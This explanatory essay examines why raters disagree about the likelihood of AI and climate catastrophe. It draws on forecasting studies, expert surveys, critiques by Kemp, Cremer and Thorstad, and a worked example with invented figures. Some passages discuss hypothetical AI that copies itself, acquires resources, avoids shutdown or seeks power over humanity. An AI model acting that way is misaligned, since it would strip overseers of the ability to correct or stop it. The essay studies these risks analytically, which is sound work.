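| Different facts | One expects warming to ruin harvests. The other expects yields to keep rising. | What could you learn in the next five years that would change your figure, and by how much? |
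| Different starting assumptions | One says nothing has ever wiped out humanity. The other says nobody has ever built anything smarter than people. | What did you compare this danger with before you looked at the details? |
| Different values | One cares most about avoiding extinction. The other cares most about people alive today. | If we agreed on every probability, would we still rank the rows differently? |
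| Different views of extra money | One says climate change is urgent. The other says it already gets trillions of dollars. | What would the next $10 million change? |

The last two sources of disagreement should affect priorities but not likelihoods. A rater who raises a probability because the outcome would be terrible, or lowers it because a field is well funded, has put part of the priority in the likelihood column.

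Raters may disagree because they have different events in mind, and this is the easiest kind of dispute to miss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" from AI can mean extinction, permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation, and that no standard method exists for estimating its probability. Claims about climate change can be just as ambiguous. In an online discussion, *Climate change problem profile*, one reader objected to a summary that covered only direct extinction, on the grounds that essentially no serious researcher thinks direct extinction is likely. Someone who says climate change could end humanity is probably thinking of a resulting war, while a person who disagrees may be considering only heat.

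Factual disputes are easier to recognise. For example, Halstead and Kemp disagree about how high carbon dioxide levels could plausibly rise, and future emissions will help to settle this.

People with the same information can disagree because they start from different assumptions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 6, while someone who counts every side that could have one will put it at 4 in 6. CSET thinks AI risk involves this kind of ignorance more than it involves chance.

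*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a related result by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If rational people start with the same assumptions, and each person's rationality and probability estimate are common knowledge among them, their estimates must be the same. So when two raters have told each other their figures and still disagree, they probably started from different assumptions, or at least one doubts the other's reasoning.

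Two donors can agree on everything else and still disagree about how to spend money. If warming makes nuclear war more likely, for example, a donor could try to cut emissions or work on nuclear policy directly. The reader puzzled by the climate row in the 2015 table had compared only the likelihoods.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

After experts and superforecasters failed to reach agreement in the XPT, some readers suspected that the participants hadn't spent enough time on the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers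 who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them.

The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside experts. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

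The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, leaving a gap of about 20 percentage points. Even the concerned group's change had little to do with the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

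Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position omitted the first claim on the concerned group's list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

Such small changes in belief are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

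### What the best question would settle

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for facts that would narrow the gap by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four, estimating how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

The best question asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These are the forecasts of the pair of opponents for whom this question had a middling effect. The study calls them Blake and Yael:

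| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To get an expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts of the evaluators' finding, using the geometric mean of odds, into a 22% chance. They weighted the last two gaps by that chance and got 21.48 points, which is 5.35% less than the original 22.7. (The rounded figures in the table give about 21.7 points, a slightly smaller reduction.)

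Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast of the finding is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. If Blake's 15% is right, it shrinks to about 20.9. Learning the answer would therefore narrow the gap mainly if Blake is right that the finding is unlikely, and then mostly because Yael would become less worried.

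Answers to several questions together might close more of the gap, but the study didn't test how people would respond to combinations. Some seemingly important developments would hardly change people's estimates. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and said such a success would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 0.12%. The median participant in each group thought faster American economic growth would make no difference.

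Participants also trusted different people. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics paid more attention to superforecasters. If the median superforecaster in 2030 put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1%.

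### Agreement over a thousand years

The participants also forecast a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale, all caused by AI. These are the medians:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
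| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to about 40% because these are medians.)

Changing the event accounted for most of the convergence. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. For the wider set of harms by the same date, the concerned group's estimate was less than five times the sceptics'. Extending the deadline to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3. A table with only the estimates for existential catastrophe would not show how much the groups agreed that AI could do severe damage.

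The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed about speed. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

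Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals when humans spread.

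One commenter thought the concerned group relied on long arguments because it had to explain why the future would differ from the past, while sceptics could simply point to the historical record. Another agreed but said that complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. A third asked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments in general or only about AI. A table-maker can check this by asking each rater about the chain from warming to failed harvests to nuclear war. A rater who accepts that chain but rejects the AI one for having too many steps needs a further reason for treating them differently.

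Disagreement about likelihood didn't always lead to disagreement about policy. One participant thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high".

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines whether differences in what AI experts know explain their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs", while those in the second saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives of its own.

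The experts who saw AI as a tool knew less about AI safety research. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Growiec and Prettner go further and cite the survey as showing that the disagreement comes partly from experts' different exposure to safety arguments.

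The survey can't establish that familiarity with the arguments makes people more worried about AI. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared). Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The safety researchers in the sample are an obvious example. They made up only about 9% of respondents, but they were well read on the subject and much more worried than the others, so they could account for a good part of the correlation. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

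Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. He randomly assigned participants to read a short passage, which was either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to show that the reading had an effect. The test was weak, because the passage took only five minutes to read and only 87 people got far enough to answer afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues' study is a better test, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and ended at 0.12%. But they were superforecasters and experts who were already sceptical, so other people might respond differently.

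The most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could reverse the argument and say that perhaps they worry because they don't understand how the systems work. The data support both explanations about equally well. A fairer test would randomly assign AI researchers to a long course on either safety arguments or something else, and compare their ratings a year later.

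### The complaint that a small group sets the ratings

Luke Kemp, who led the *Climate Endgame* paper, and Carla Zoe Cremer objected to who gets to judge these risks. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the most influential approach to existential risk, which they called "techno-utopian", reflected the values of a small and unrepresentative group. They wanted people with more varied views to help define the risks and choose how to respond.

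Some evidence supports the complaint. Many of the XPT's experts had been to effective altruism meetups, and a funder's staff helped choose the concerned group in the 2023 study. Values also affect a table before anyone gives a number, since anyone who defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential has to decide which futures would fulfil that potential.

Larger groups are worried too, including the AI researchers in the 2023 survey and Saeri and colleagues' experts, which makes it less likely that a small circle invented the concern. But both groups consist of AI experts, and neither rated climate change, so their answers can't show whether a more varied group would rank the two risks in the same order.

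Another reply is that a representative group may be no better at estimating probabilities. The American graduates' estimates for AI changed enormously depending on how the institute asked the question. This is a good reason not to fill in the likelihood column by vote, but much of Cremer and Kemp's case still holds, because the public has as much right as any expert to say which harms count and how much risk is acceptable.

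*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes a similar point about scientific experiments that could conceivably cause a disaster. It objects that the acceptable level of risk depends on the personal standards of whichever scientists the facility's managers choose to consult. Those scientists may represent neither the public nor risk analysts. A funder could avoid this by asking a varied public panel to set the acceptable level of risk and specialists from several fields to estimate the likelihoods.

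### Thorstad's complaint about thin arguments

David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate for AI among Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks people give large probabilities to strange claims without enough argument. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he examined mathematical results that are supposed to show that AI agents would probably seek power, and argued that the leading ones face five challenges. He has also pointed out that a toddler or a toad could achieve more of its goals with more power, but this doesn't mean that either will try to overthrow humanity. To conclude that an AI will try to take power because power would help it, someone has to show that the attempt would make sense to the AI, given its downsides and its chance of success.

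Thorstad makes the same complaint about climate change. He began a series of essays on exaggerated risks with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Accepting his criticism would therefore lower the ratings for both AI and climate change, and might not change their order.

Thorstad's critics reply that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are strange. He finds it implausible that AI would disempower humanity, but others find it implausible that people would keep control of something much more capable than themselves. If each side demands extensive argument only from the other, neither will change its mind. Thorstad's standard is therefore most useful when a rater applies it to every row of the table, including those that rate a danger as negligible.

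He also challenges longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected number of centuries it will survive is:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ... = (1 − r) / r

If the risk stayed at Ord's total of 1 in 6 every century, humanity could expect to survive five more centuries. If donors removed all of this century's risk, the expected number would rise to six. At a constant risk of 1% per century, removing this century's risk would raise it from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so if the risk never falls, removing this century's share is no more valuable when the risk is higher.

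*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that Thorstad's challenge fails. One reply to the challenge is that the risk may fall sharply once humanity gets through the present period. If it dropped to 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a 1 in 6 risk this century would gain about 167 centuries. Someone who gave that drop only a 10% chance, and otherwise expected the risk to stay at 1 in 6, would still expect a gain of about 18 centuries. Thorstad could reply that the 10% needs an argument too. The two sides would then disagree about how safe the distant future will be, and a better estimate of this century's risk wouldn't settle that.

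### A worked diagnosis

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, fill in the same table for the period to 2100. Ana gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and climate change 0.1%, while Ben gives AI 0.1% and climate change 1%. Ana thinks AI is 100 times as likely as climate change to cause one, and Ben thinks climate change is ten times as likely as AI. All the figures in this example are invented, but the method works for any pair of raters.

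**Asking what event each rater has in mind can explain a disagreement.** Ana had counted only existential catastrophes, including a permanent loss of control to AI, and had left out wars made more likely by warming. Ben had counted only extinction for AI, but for climate change he had counted any disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, including wars. They agree to rate the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and to count a war under climate change if it wouldn't have happened without warming. Ana now gives climate change 0.8% and Ben keeps it at 1%, so they almost agree about that risk. For AI, Ana now gives 8% and Ben gives 0.4%.

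It helps to ask raters which facts would change their figures. Ana and Ben each split their AI estimate into the chance that AI surpasses people at nearly all work by 2070 and the chance of catastrophe if it does. Ana's 8% is 80% × 10%, and Ben's 0.4% is 20% × 2%. Ben says evidence of faster progress would change his first number, so Ana shows him METR's recent findings. He raises it to 60%, which brings his estimate to 1.2%.

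**Raters can ask what each of them compared the danger with.** Ana compared it with what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Ben compared it with earlier technologies, none of which killed a tenth of humanity in five years. To see how much this matters, each recalculates the second number using the other's comparison. Ana's falls from 10% to 3%, and Ben's rises from 2% to 8%.

| | Ana: AI | Ben: AI | Ana: climate | Ben: climate |
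|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Same event | 8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Same facts | 8% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Each using the other's comparison | 2.4% | 4.8% | | |

When Ana and Ben swap comparisons, Ben's estimate for AI becomes higher than Ana's, so the choice of comparison is the main source of their remaining disagreement. They can stop there if they only need to explain the likelihood column. The table should give both figures, 8% and 1.2%, with the comparison used for each.

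If they also have to divide a budget, they need to answer the questions about values and money. Ben now rates AI and climate change almost equally, so his choice will depend mostly on what the next $10 million could do in each field. Ana still thinks AI is ten times as likely as climate change to cause the catastrophe, but she could fund climate work if she found a neglected project that removed enough risk per dollar to make up for that difference.
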